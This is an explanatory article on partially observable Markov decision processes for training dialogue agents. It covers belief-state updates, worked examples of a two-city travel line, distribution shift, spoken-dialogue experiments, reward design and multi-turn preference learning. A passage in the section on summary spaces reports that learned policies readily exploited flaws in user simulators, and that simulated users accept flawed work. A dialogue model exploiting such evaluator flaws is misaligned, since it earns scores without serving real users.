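# Partially observable Markov decision processes for training dialogue agents, and what they say about learning under distribution shift

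## Dialogue as a decision problem with a hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act step by step without seeing everything it needs to know. A standard example is a robot that cannot tell one corridor from another. In dialogue research, the agent is a computer system that converses with people, and it mainly cannot see what the person wants. Researchers use the model to train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores and shifts toward the actions that score well. They first applied it to telephone services for flights and train times, and later to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots.

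The model is older than either use. Åström (1965) studied it as a control problem in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. In *Using Markov decision process for learning dialogue strategies*, Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (1998) modeled dialogue as a Markov decision process, a simpler model in which the agent can see the state. Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000), in *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, then treated the user's intentions, which a system can only infer, as the state.

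Dialogue systems, from telephone systems to chatbots, have faced the difficulty of learning from one set of conversations and then having to hold different ones. Laying out the parts of the model helps specify what can differ.

### When the agent can see the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts step by step and always knows its current situation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives P(s'|s,a), the probability that the agent lands in state s' after it takes action a in state s. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state.

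Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The designer therefore has to include in the state anything from the past that still affects future states or rewards.

A policy is the rule or trained model that picks the next action. The return is the sum of the rewards over one conversation, and the horizon, H, is the number of turns the agent takes in it. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many versions also have a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Because conversations end, γ can equal 1, in which case the return is a plain sum.

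Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, gives a small example in which a telephone system books travel between cities. It earns 10 points for printing the right ticket and loses 10 for printing the wrong one. Each question costs a point. (Rewards for real conversations are much harder to write down.)

*Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* starts by defining the state of a conversation as the entire dialogue so far. This state is visible, and it trivially has the Markov property because it leaves nothing out. But the number of possible transcripts has no limit, so no collection of calls is big enough to estimate what follows each one. Singh, Kearns and colleagues had 146 calls to a train-timetable service and 227 to a service that read out e-mail. They reduced each transcript to a few variables, such as whether the system had obtained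 the departure city, which made the calculations feasible but risked discarding something that mattered. Language models now take the whole transcript as input, so they use the definition of state that was impractical in the 1990s.

### When it cannot

The variable "departure city obtained" records what the recogniser heard. The caller may have said something else. In a POMDP the state is the truth about the caller, the agent never sees it, and the agent works from observations that depend on it. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, write the model as a list of eight parts, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ, b₀). On a travel line they look like this:

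| Part | Symbol | On a travel line |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | The caller's goal, the words the caller really spoke, and the relevant history of the call |
| Actions | A | "What city are you leaving from?", "Was that Boston?", issuing a ticket |
| Transition probability | T | How likely the goal is to change, and what the caller is likely to say next |
| Reward | R | +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one, −1 per question |
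| Observations | O | The recogniser's guesses, with a confidence score for each |
| Observation probability | Z | How often the recogniser outputs "Austin" when the caller said "Boston" |
| Discount | γ | How much less a later reward counts |
| Initial belief | b₀ | The odds on each goal before the caller speaks |

Zhang, Cai and colleagues set the probabilities in T and Z by hand in *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2001), which models a tour guide to the Forbidden City with 40 states, 18 actions and 25 observations. They assumed that a visitor's intention stays the same until the guide has dealt with it, and they admitted that their observation probabilities relied heavily on the developer's experience. Later groups estimated the probabilities from recorded calls, which Williams says usually takes a few hundred calls or fewer. Either way, the probabilities describe a particular set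 of users and a particular recogniser.

Since the agent cannot see the state, it keeps a belief state: a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything it has observed so far. At each turn the policy picks an action from the belief state, the agent collects a reward, the hidden state moves on, and a new observation arrives. The agent then revises its belief by the rule

b'(s') = η P(o|s',a) Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s)

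where the sum runs over all the states s the agent might have been in. The sum carries the old belief b forward through whatever may have changed during the turn. The factor P(o|s',a) then raises the states that make the observation o likely and lowers the rest. The constant η equals 1/P(o|b,a) and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues call a correctly computed belief state a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its knowledge of the present state. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Computing the belief correctly requires the right T, Z and b₀.

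### Boston or Austin

Suppose a caller wants to fly to either Boston or Austin, with equal probability. The recogniser identifies the right city 80% of the time, and its errors are independent across utterances. This accuracy is realistic, since Williams reports that a recogniser for American cities and states in a deployed AT&T system was right 77.6% of the time.

The system asks for the city and recognizes the answer as "Boston". The caller's goal does not change during the call, so the sum in the update rule leaves the belief in each city at 0.5. Boston gets 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and Austin gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives a belief of 0.80 in Boston. The system asks again and recognizes the same answer. Boston gets 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64 and Austin gets 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the belief in Boston rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94.

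If the speech recognizer returns "Austin" the third time, the belief in Boston drops back to 0.80. The MDP system that Williams used for comparison kept a single guess and revised it with each new recognition. A system that always adopted the latest result would now switch to Austin, even though the recognizer had returned "Boston" twice.

When should the system stop asking? Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP has no special category of information-gathering actions. A question competes with every other action on expected return. The best achievable return from a belief b, written V(b), satisfies

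V(b) = max over a of [ r(b,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b') ]

with the sum over the observations that might come next. Apply Williams's rewards to the two cities, with γ at 1. Issuing a Boston ticket at a belief of 0.80 is worth 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6 points. Asking once more costs a point, but it leads to a belief of 0.94 with probability 0.68 and back to even odds otherwise, and works out at 6.9. So the system should ask again. Carried through, the calculation says to keep asking until one city is two hearings ahead. That policy asks 2.9 questions on average, issues the right ticket 94% of the time and has an expected return of 5.9.

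Suppose the recogniser's accuracy falls to 60%, perhaps because callers now use mobile phones in noisy streets, but the system still uses the old accuracy figure. After the recogniser outputs "Boston" twice, the true probability that the caller wants Boston is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, while the system's belief is still 0.94.

This is distribution shift, a difference between the conversations in training and those in use, and here we can calculate exactly how much it hurts performance. The old policy now asks 3.8 questions on average and issues the right ticket 69% of the time. Its expected return is zero, the same as it would get by asking nothing and choosing the ticket by coin toss.

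The false belief causes only part of that loss. A system using the correct accuracy of 60% would ask once, issue the ticket and average 1 point, because further questions would lose more points than they gain. Of the 5.9 points lost, 4.9 are therefore due to the worse telephone line and 1 to acting on outdated probabilities. A fall in performance after deployment combines both losses, and better training can recover only the part caused by outdated probabilities.

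### Where training and use can differ

The recogniser is one thing that can change between training and testing. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) groups such changes by whether they affect the model's initial states, dynamics, reward or observations. These categories also work well for dialogue, with one addition.

A change in the mix of users changes the distribution of initial states. If 80% of callers now want Austin but the system still starts from even odds, hearing "Boston" once raises its belief that the caller wants Boston to 0.80, when the true probability is 0.50.

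The dynamics include how users respond. They are most likely to differ between training and deployment when a user simulator, a program or model that plays the user, replaces people during training. If a simulated caller says yes to every confirmation, asking "Was that Boston?" wastes a point, and the policy learns to skip the question, although a real caller would have used it to correct a mistake. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulator-induced shift and describes language models playing the user that accept flawed work in much the same way. The dynamics can also shift without a simulator, because real users change their habits over time.

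The 60% recogniser is a shift in the observation channel. A subtler shift occurs when the average accuracy stays at 80% but the errors stop being independent. If an accent makes the recogniser mishear a caller the same way every time, the second "Boston" adds no information, so the true probability stays at 0.80 while the belief rises to 0.94. Typed chat has no recogniser. Its uncertainty lies in how people word what they want, which a modeller can attribute to the channel or to the user's behaviour.

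The reward shifts when the training score is not what users care about. Suppose training penalizes a wrong ticket by 10 points, but a penalty of 100 would reflect the harm to the caller. The best policy would then wait for a lead of three hearings, so a policy that stops at two stops too early, even if all its probabilities are right.

A change of policy can also change which conversations occur, even if the users, the recogniser and the reward stay the same. Suppose the training data are recordings of an old system that issued a ticket after a single hearing. A new policy that asks twice will get one "Boston" and one "Austin" in 32% of calls, a situation that appears in none of the recordings. Wang and colleagues call this policy-induced shift. A related term, coverage, is the extent to which the training data include the conversations that a better policy would produce.

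Theoretical work often gives the agent information that a dialogue system can't expect to have. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) represents a change in dynamics or reward as a context variable that the policy receives as input. A telephone system isn't told when the line becomes noisy. It would have to infer the change from the calls themselves, which in effect makes the context another hidden part of the state.

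### On-policy and off-policy data

Policy-induced shift depends on which policy produced the training conversations. Data are on-policy when the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy when another did, such as an older system or a human operator.

With language models, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training applies separately to the transcript so far and the next reply. In static-context training, the model is trained to reply to fixed, recorded transcripts. It may generate the replies itself, but it did not produce the transcripts, so Wang and colleagues class the method as off-policy with respect to the conversation history. The model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Their example is a maths tutor that makes a small mistake in the first turn. A real student would object or get confused, and a tutor trained only on flawless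 transcripts has had no practice at recovering.

In interactive training, the current policy holds whole conversations with a user or a simulator and learns from them. *MIMESIS* (2026), a recent example, trains an agent through conversations with a frozen language model that has already learned to play the user. The agent's replies depend only on the public conversation, never on the simulator's private thoughts, which are part of the hidden state in POMDP terms. The learning step adjusts the agent's own replies and treats the user's turns only as context.

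On-policy data address only policy-induced shift. The agent produces these conversations with the simulator, and whether it would produce similar ones with people depends on how closely the simulator resembles people.

### What would count as a check

Because training and use can differ in so many ways, a theory that could predict the resulting loss of performance would be valuable. We can call such a theory empirically checked if it bases its predictions on measurable quantities and someone has compared those predictions with results on real users.

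The two-city calculation uses the recogniser's accuracy, which can be measured, to predict that the share of right tickets will fall from 94% to 69%. To test this prediction, someone would have to run the system on a line with that recogniser and measure the share of tickets that callers accept as right. The prediction might well be wrong, because real callers hang up, or speak more slowly when the system asks again, and the calculation accounts for neither.

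Early work on dialogue POMDPs could not test how a policy performs when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Williams recounts that researchers wrote down the probabilities, computed a policy from them, and then measured its average return on those same probabilities. In his own small travel system, the POMDP policy's advantage over the MDP policy grows as recognition errors rise, which is good evidence for tracking a belief. The result does not show what happens when the error rate in the model is wrong.

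Wang and colleagues address distribution shift directly by proving error bounds, which are upper limits on how much return a system can lose to it. In their experiments, however, language models play all the users. Even the reference condition that they label a proxy human is a simulator with access to the correct answers.

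## Tracking what the user wants in spoken dialogue systems

Speech recognition errors were the main reason researchers moved from MDPs to POMDPs. In 2013, Young and colleagues reported that recognisers still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as cars and public places. Recognisers attach a confidence score to each result, and commercial systems accepted results above a threshold and rejected the rest. This method worked badly. For the AT&T city recogniser, Williams reports a correct-accept rate of only 60.3%, while errors still got through at a rate of 4.9%.

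One recognition error could ruin a whole call. Williams reproduces an example from Communicator, a travel system at Carnegie Mellon University. The system asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser turned the answer into "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece. The caller said "Neither". The recogniser got that right, but the system could not use the answer and repeated its question. The caller gave in and said Georgia, heard that the flight would leave from Athens, and asked to start over. The system kept only one hypothesis about what the caller wanted, so it had no alternatives to consider when that hypothesis was wrong.

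### NJFun and the limits of a visible state

An MDP system could learn to work around a bad recogniser, up to a point. NJFun was an AT&T telephone service that helped people find things to do in New Jersey, such as wine tasting near Lambertville in the morning. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, used it to settle two questions that designers argued about: whether to ask open questions ("How may I help you?") or narrow ones, and when to confirm what the recogniser had heard. (The paper first appeared in 2002.)

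The system's state had seven variables, including which item it was asking for (activity, place or time), how many times it had asked, and whether the recogniser's confidence was low, medium or high. Only 62 combinations could occur. In 42 of them the system had two sensible options, which makes 2^42, or about four trillion, possible policies.

Fifty-four AT&T employees called NJFun to carry out six set tasks, while the system chose between its options at random. The researchers estimated the MDP's probabilities from the resulting 311 calls. The chance of moving from state s to state s' after action a is the number of times that happened, divided by the number of times the system took action a in state s. The best policy computed from those probabilities opens with "How may I help you?", asks narrower questions if that fails, and confirms mainly when confidence is low.

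Another 21 employees tried the learned policy in 124 calls. The share of calls in which the system searched for exactly the right thing rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance). A measure that gave partial credit improved significantly, but the callers' own ratings didn't change. The share of exactly right searches rose from 46% to 69% on each person's last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, though that drop could be chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited practised callers because each person in training made several calls, and they say a service used mainly by novices might need retraining.

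They also tested whether the MDP was a good model of callers. They drew 1,000 policies at random and compared the return the MDP predicted for each with the average reward in the training calls that happened to follow it. The two were correlated, and the best-fitting line had a slope close to 1. But the MDP's probabilities were estimated from those same calls, so the test is weak evidence that the MDP would fit new calls.

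The paper's figures let us compare the learned policy's predicted performance with its results on new calls. The policy's estimated average reward under the MDP was 0.534, which corresponds to completing 77% of calls. The test callers completed 64%. That shortfall would be about three standard errors if the calls were independent, but 21 people made all 124, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. A shortfall is to be expected, because choosing the best of four trillion policies using estimates from 311 calls tends to favor one whose estimate is too high. This is an early case in which we can compare a predicted return with a result from real users, although Singh and colleagues had no theory of how large the gap should be.

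NJFun kept only one value for each item. If the recogniser returned "Lambertville" and then "Morristown", the state could record low confidence but not that both towns were still possible. According to Young and colleagues, work on MDPs slowed once researchers saw that performance was limited because MDPs did not explicitly model uncertainty.

### Splitting the hidden state

The POMDP for the Forbidden City guide mixed two things together: its observation probabilities covered both how visitors talk and how the recogniser mishears them. Williams, Poupart and Young (2005), in *Using Factored Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations*, separated them. They divided the hidden state into the user's goal g, the user's latest act u (what the person really said) and the history h, which records such things as whether the caller has mentioned a destination yet. In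 the notation of Young and colleagues' review, the belief update then becomes

b'(g',u',h') = η P(o|u') P(u'|g',a) Σ P(g'|g,a) Σ P(h'|g',u',h,a) b(g,h)

where the first sum runs over old goals g and the second over old histories h. It contains four models:

- The observation model, P(o|u'), gives the probability that the recogniser returns o when the caller said u'.
- The user model, P(u'|g',a), gives the probability that a caller with goal g' says u' after the system's action a.
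- The goal model, P(g'|g,a), covers changes of mind, as when a caller hears that there are no direct flights and decides to accept a stop.
- The history model, P(h'|g',u',h,a), brings the record up to date, and can be a fixed rule.

The user model lets the system account for how people usually answer questions. Suppose the system asks where the caller is flying to, and the recogniser gives a probability of 0.5 to "from Boston" and 0.4 to "to Boston". If nine callers in ten answer the question they were asked, "to Boston" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and "from Boston" gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing by the sum of the two gives a belief of 0.88 in "to Boston", although the recogniser ranked it second.

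The belief state can also use the recogniser's lower-ranked guesses. Williams says that when the top guess is wrong, the right answer is further down the list about half the time. Suppose a service covers 100 cities, and the recogniser first returns Austin at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3, then, when the system asks again, Houston at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3. Boston is never the top guess, but if we spread the remaining probability evenly over the other cities, multiply the two results and normalise, Boston has a belief of 0.97. A system that looked only at the top guess would be choosing between Austin and Houston.

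Splitting the state also helps with distribution shift, because developers can estimate the models separately. If callers move to noisier phones, the observation model goes out of date, but developers can keep the others. If the service attracts a different kind of caller, they need new data for the user model.

### Making the calculation feasible

A slot is one piece of information the system needs, such as the departure city. Williams considers a modest service with four slots and 1,000 possible values for each, which gives 10^12 possible goals and about as many possible user acts. A direct belief update would go through every combination of old and new goals with old and new acts, or about 10^48 steps, while the caller waits. Finding the best policy is even harder than updating the belief.

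The Hidden Information State model, developed by Young and colleagues, reduces computation by grouping goals that the conversation has not yet distinguished. At the start, all goals are in one group, called a partition. Williams illustrates the technique with a voice dialler. If the recogniser returns "Jason", the system splits the directory into people called Jason and everyone else. If it then returns "Williams", each partition splits again, making four. The system keeps one probability per partition, and merges the least likely partitions when there are too many. Partitioning preserves the links between slots, which matter because first names go with particular surnames and businesses with particular places. The drawback is that the model assumes the caller's goal hardly changes.

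Bayesian Update of Dialogue State (BUDS) makes the opposite trade-off. It gives each slot its own probabilities and connects the slots in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which. In a tourist service, the kind of food and the part of town might each depend on the type of venue but not on each other. BUDS can follow a caller who changes their mind, and it covers every value of every slot, but Young and colleagues point out that it can handle only a limited number of connections between slots. The tourist network, for example, could not represent a cluster of Chinese restaurants in one district, because it has no direct link between food and part of town.

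Both methods make the belief state manageable, but the policy still has to cover far too many beliefs and actions. The usual solution was to learn the policy in a much smaller "summary space". For example, a weather service covering N cities has 1 + 2N actions: ask for the city, confirm any of the N cities, or give the forecast for any of them. In practice, only the most likely city is worth confirming, so three actions are enough: ask for the city, confirm the most likely one, or give its forecast. The policy's input is a short list of features, typically 5 to 25, such as the belief in the most likely city and whether the caller has confirmed it. The policy selects a summary action, and a simple rule fills in the city.

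A correctly computed belief state keeps everything relevant about the past, but this shortcut's dozen hand-picked features may not. Young and colleagues warn that when features miss relevant history, the learned policy can contain errors. Even in summary space, learning took around 100,000 conversations, so developers trained policies with user simulators, whose flaws the policies readily exploited. Williams notes that these systems therefore contained two separate models of the user. The simple one inside the belief tracker and the more elaborate one that simulated the caller in training could each be wrong about real people.

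### Testing belief tracking on simulated and real callers

The ticket-booking system in the Boston and Austin example comes from the 2005 report, where it serves three cities. Its 6 possible trips, 18 things a caller can say and 18 possible histories give 1,944 states, plus one for the end of the call. Williams and colleagues compared a POMDP policy with an MDP policy that had 11 states and a set of hand-written rules for contradictory answers. They varied the recogniser's error rate from 0% to 65% and estimated the MDP's return from 10,000 simulated calls at each setting. The POMDP policy had a higher return at every setting.

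Williams, Poupart and Young measured the POMDP's lead over the MDP in a follow-up, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, which added confidence scores and varied how informative they were. At an error rate of 50%, with scores that carried no information, the POMDP averaged 0.7 points a call and the MDP −3.1. Very informative scores raised the POMDP's average to 3.2. In this task, then, tracking a belief added 3.8 points by itself, more than the 2.5 added by very informative scores. As in other early tests, though, the POMDP's model described the simulated callers exactly.

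The 2005 report also contains a small test of distribution shift. Because error rates vary considerably between callers, Williams and colleagues trained policies for error rates of 15%, 35% and 55% and ran each at other rates. Performance changed gradually, and they concluded that the policies were not "brittle". The design is good because all three policies face the same conditions at any given error rate, so the differences between them show how much performance is lost by training for the wrong rate, separately from the loss caused by a worse recogniser. However, only the error rate changed. The errors stayed random, and the simulated callers still followed the model's assumptions exactly.

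Young and colleagues report a comparison of three systems that separates the effect of belief tracking from that of policy learning. The first used hand-written rules and only the recogniser's top guess, the second tracked beliefs with BUDS but had a hand-written policy, and the third combined BUDS with a learned policy. Each system gave tourist information to a simulated user and earned 20 points for a successful conversation, less one point per turn. Confusion rates (the chance that a piece of information reaching the system is wrong) ran from 0% to 50%, with 5,000 conversations for each plotted point. The three systems did equally well when errors were rare. As errors increased, both BUDS systems did better than the first, and the learned policy did better than the hand-written policy.

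In the 2010 Spoken Dialog Challenge, dialogue systems took calls from members of the public who wanted bus information, often on mobile phones in noisy places. Carnegie Mellon University ran an automated bus-information line for Pittsburgh outside office hours, and the organisers let other research groups' systems answer the calls after a preliminary test. In their review, Young and colleagues plot the probability of success against the word error rate for two POMDP systems and the university's own hand-coded system. The hand-coded system did slightly better at low error rates, and the POMDP systems did better at high ones. They also write that the POMDP systems "consistently outperformed" the baseline, which is a stronger claim than the plotted results support.

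The pattern matches the simulations, and it is more impressive because the hand-coded system had been refined for years, while the POMDP systems were quick to build. The trial measured the error rate of each call but did not control it. A call can go badly because of traffic noise, an accent or a confused caller, and we can't tell from the results which of these problems belief tracking helped with.

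### Trackers in unfamiliar conversations

In 2013 the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge tested trackers on their own. The organisers supplied about 15,000 recorded conversations between people and dialogue systems, and nine research groups submitted 27 entries that tried to infer what the users wanted. On two of the four test sets, fewer than half of the entries beat simple baselines, and the organisers called generalization a key problem. A tracker that did well on one test set could evidently lose its advantage on another. Tracking helped most with systems whose confidence scores were poor at telling right results from wrong ones, which fits the original argument for belief states.

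The third challenge focused mainly on generalization. It tested trackers on new slots, meaning kinds of information they had not learned to follow (Williams et al., 2016). This is a more severe change than a noisier telephone line, because a POMDP with the wrong error rate can still represent the user's goal, while one without a slot for parking cannot represent a user who wants parking.

These challenges measured how accurately a tracker infers what the user wants from conversations that another system has already held. They therefore did not measure policy-induced shift, which occurs when a policy acts on the tracker's output and changes the course of the conversation.

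### Why the belief state fell out of use

For each possible goal, POMDP trackers calculate how likely the user would be to say what the recogniser heard. Neural trackers predict the goal directly from the conversation, without separate models of the user and the recogniser. *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) explains that neural trackers prevailed because POMDP trackers took a lot of computation, handled only one domain at a time in practice, and coped poorly when a user changed goals, for example from a French restaurant to an Italian one.

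The neural trackers were more accurate but overconfident. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of conversations that range over several domains, the best trackers of the time got the user's complete goal right in about 60% of turns, and they assigned full confidence to their wrong answers. Neural trackers that did produce a belief state reached only about 50%, so most developers preferred the ones that gave a single answer. Many of these copied values out of the conversation, which produces no probabilities for the alternatives. The leading methods for training policies then used the tracker's single best guess as the state, in effect treating dialogue as an MDP again.

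van Niekerk and colleagues tried to restore the missing uncertainty. They trained ten copies of a tracker on different random subsets of the data. If the copies all hesitate between the same two answers, the user was probably ambiguous. If each copy is sure of a different answer, the input is probably unlike anything in training, which makes disagreement a possible warning of distribution shift. They measured it by taking the uncertainty of the averaged prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual copies. Running ten trackers took 768 milliseconds a turn, against 78 for one, so they trained a single network to imitate the group, including, in one version, its disagreements.

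They then trained policies with a user simulator and tested six systems with 380 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, collecting about 550 conversations for each system. The systems in each pair below use the same tracker and differ only in the information that reaches the policy.

| Tracker | What the policy receives | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
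| Single tracker | Best guess only | 78.7% | 49.0% |
| Single tracker | Best guess and confidence | 83.3% | 67.1% |
| Imitates the group's average | Best guess only | 82.3% | 64.1% |
| Imitates the group's average | Adds confidence and total uncertainty | 86.8% | 68.3% |
| Also imitates its disagreements | Best guess only | 83.8% | 66.3% |
| Also imitates its disagreements | Adds confidence and disagreement | 85.2% | 71.6% |

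In the human trial, uncertainty information raised the success rate in all three pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a policy benefits from information about its tracker's uncertainty, even when the tracker's accuracy stays the same. But the 18-point gain in the first pair probably exaggerates the benefit. The second tracker was only about a point more accurate than the first, and the third was almost level with it, yet their systems succeeded 64% and 66% of the time without uncertainty information. Each system in the trial used one trained policy, and the first system without uncertainty information may have had a poor one. The gains of 4 and 5 points in the other pairs look more typical.

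The simulator was a poor guide to how well these systems would do with people. Success rates were 14 to 30 percentage points lower with people, although part of the drop may come from a change in the measure, since the human users judged success for themselves. The system that did best with the simulator came second with people, behind the one whose policy had access to the trackers' disagreement.

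## Turning goals for a whole conversation into rewards

A belief state gives the probabilities of what a caller wants, but the system still has to choose whether to confirm the city, ask for the date or issue the ticket. In commercial telephone systems, a designer made these choices in a flow chart. Williams estimates that a large design had about 100 pages of charts covering perhaps 1,000 situations, and says that designers often made educated guesses about the best action in each. For example, the system could confirm a city outright ("Are you leaving from Boston?") or in passing ("Ok, Boston. And where to?"). Callers respond more predictably when asked outright, but this makes the call longer and can be tedious.

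With reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward that specifies what a good conversation achieves and what counts against it, and training finds the turns that achieve that goal. Young and colleagues count this as a key benefit of the POMDP approach because the reward makes the design criteria explicit.

Another way to avoid drawing a flow chart is to train a system to imitate the replies in recorded conversations. An imitator is usually only as good as the agent it copies. Suppose the recordings come from a travel line that issues a ticket after hearing the city once, and its recogniser is right 80% of the time. A perfect imitator will also give one caller in five the wrong ticket. Williams thinks it is more promising to imitate a human expert who controls the system live and sees only the recogniser's output. But he thinks it is unclear whether anyone could make good use of a whole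 list of probabilities during a call.

### When another question pays

In the earlier travel line example, the system has heard "Boston" once, so its belief in Boston is 0.80. Under Williams's rewards, issuing the ticket now is worth 6 points.

Suppose the system may ask one more question and must then issue a ticket. With probability 0.68 it hears "Boston" again, its belief in Boston rises to 0.94, and the ticket is worth 8.8 points. With probability 0.32 it hears "Austin", its belief returns to even odds, and either ticket is worth 0 on average. Asking is worth 0.68 × 8.8 + 0.32 × 0 − 1 = 5 points, one less than issuing the ticket now. The difference is the one-point penalty for asking, since the answer cannot improve the choice of ticket. After a second "Boston" the system issues the ticket it would have issued anyway, and after "Austin" it has no better choice than Boston.

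Suppose the system can now ask one more question if the answers conflict. From even odds, another answer brings the belief in one of the cities to 0.80, so being at even odds is worth 6 − 1 = 5 points instead of 0. Asking is now worth 0.68 × 8.8 + 0.32 × 5 − 1 = 6.6 points, and the system should ask. With no limit on the number of questions, the value rises to 6.9. Asking is worth more because the system can ask again after a conflicting answer, and only a calculation that looks at least two questions ahead includes that benefit.

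Williams describes a line of work in which the dialogue system picks the action with the highest immediate utility, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. On the travel line, such a system would never ask a question. Before the caller speaks, a ticket chosen by coin toss is worth 0 points and a question is worth −1, so the system would issue the ticket. The designer could fix this by giving questions a positive score, but would then have to work out by hand how much each question helps in each situation.

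The same problem arose again with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Training on single replies in this way has a horizon of one. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes how this work began with single replies and has since moved on to whole conversations.

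In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024) explain why judging replies one at a time misleads even a careful rater. Suppose a user's request leaves out something the chatbot needs to know. One candidate reply answers anyway and the other asks for the missing detail. The rater can't tell which is better without seeing what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it. Similarly, a seller's overly high opening price looks bad on its own but may be part of a good strategy.

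### Success, length and satisfaction

The most common reward for telephone systems was success minus length. The tourist-information experiments, for example, gave 20 points for success and subtracted one per turn. On the two-city travel line, this would produce the same policy as Williams's reward, because both score a right ticket 20 points higher than a wrong one, and adding a constant to every conversation's score doesn't change which policy is best.

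The ratio between the penalties matters. If the penalty for each question is 1.5 points instead of 1, the best policy on the travel line is to ask once and then issue the ticket, and the share of correct tickets drops from 94% to 80%. A designer therefore needs a way to tell which penalty is right.

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed to get the prices from users. They start from a comparison of two Italian train-timetable systems. Agent A confirmed each item explicitly and succeeded more often, while Agent B confirmed in passing and needed about half as many turns. The researchers who ran that comparison had no way to say which difference mattered more. Under PARADISE, people hold conversations with the systems and rate their satisfaction, and a linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

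Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

The costs cᵢ are measures such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs, which are utterances that correct a misunderstanding. N expresses each measure as standard deviations from its average, so that the weights α and wᵢ are comparable. Task success, κ, is (P(A) − P(E))/(1 − P(E)), where P(A) is how often the information exchanged matches the caller's assigned task and P(E) is how often it would match by chance.

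Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to task success and 0.78 to repairs, and together the two explain 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The number of utterances drops out because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. Agent B comes out ahead, at 0.44 against −0.44, although it completes the task less often. (The difference falls short of significance.)

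In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) then used a PARADISE function as the reward for a system that read e-mail aloud over the telephone and learned from conversations with people. Young and colleagues report that when researchers fit such functions, success and length are usually the best predictors, which is why most systems kept the simpler reward.

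PARADISE has two weaknesses as a reward. First, its weights were fitted to conversations with existing agents, and training a policy to maximise the function will lead it to conversations unlike those. Walker and colleagues warn against applying a function to other agents or tasks. Second, experimenters can compute κ because they told each caller what to ask for, but they have no such record for a caller with a real train to catch.

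### Comparing whole conversations

People often find it easier to say which of two conversations went better than to score either one. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers conversation x to conversation x' is σ(r(x) − r(x')). Here r(x) is the hidden score of conversation x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one conversation scores one point higher than the other, the rater picks it 73% of the time.

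This assumes that one scale fits every choice, and it can't represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Shani and colleagues avoid the assumption by looking for a policy that no other policy beats, a Nash equilibrium in the language of game theory. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), has the policy compete against itself. It holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates which one a rater would choose. The probability of each reply y to a transcript x then changes according to

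π_new(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x)^(αη) π(y|x)^(1−αη) e^(ηQ(x,y))

where π is the current policy, μ is the model before reinforcement learning, η sets the size of the step and α sets how strongly training holds the policy to μ. The quantity Q(x,y) is the chance that a conversation continuing with y will beat a fresh one by the same policy, minus a penalty for drifting from μ. A clarifying question can therefore gain probability because of how the conversation ends. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the equilibrium when the algorithm can calculate Q exactly for every transcript. The bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to the number of updates, but it can grow with the cube of the horizon.

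They tested a neural-network version on a teaching task. The teacher had to explain a topic without knowing beforehand how the student preferred to learn. A student might, for example, like discussion and become anxious in lectures. Gemini, a Google language model, wrote example conversations, small models learned from them to play both parts, and Gemini Ultra judged which of two conversations was better. It preferred RLHF on whole conversations to RLHF on single turns 55% of the time when the teacher had 770 million parameters, and 82% of the time when it had 3 billion. The best version of MTPO beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time with the smaller teacher and over 90% with the larger.

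In a second task, a car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, so the researchers could compare learning from preferences with learning from the price. MTPO reached an average reward of 58.6 when it learned from a model of the preferences, compared with 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the price. A policy can apparently learn a numerical goal from comparisons alone, at least when the comparisons are based on that number.

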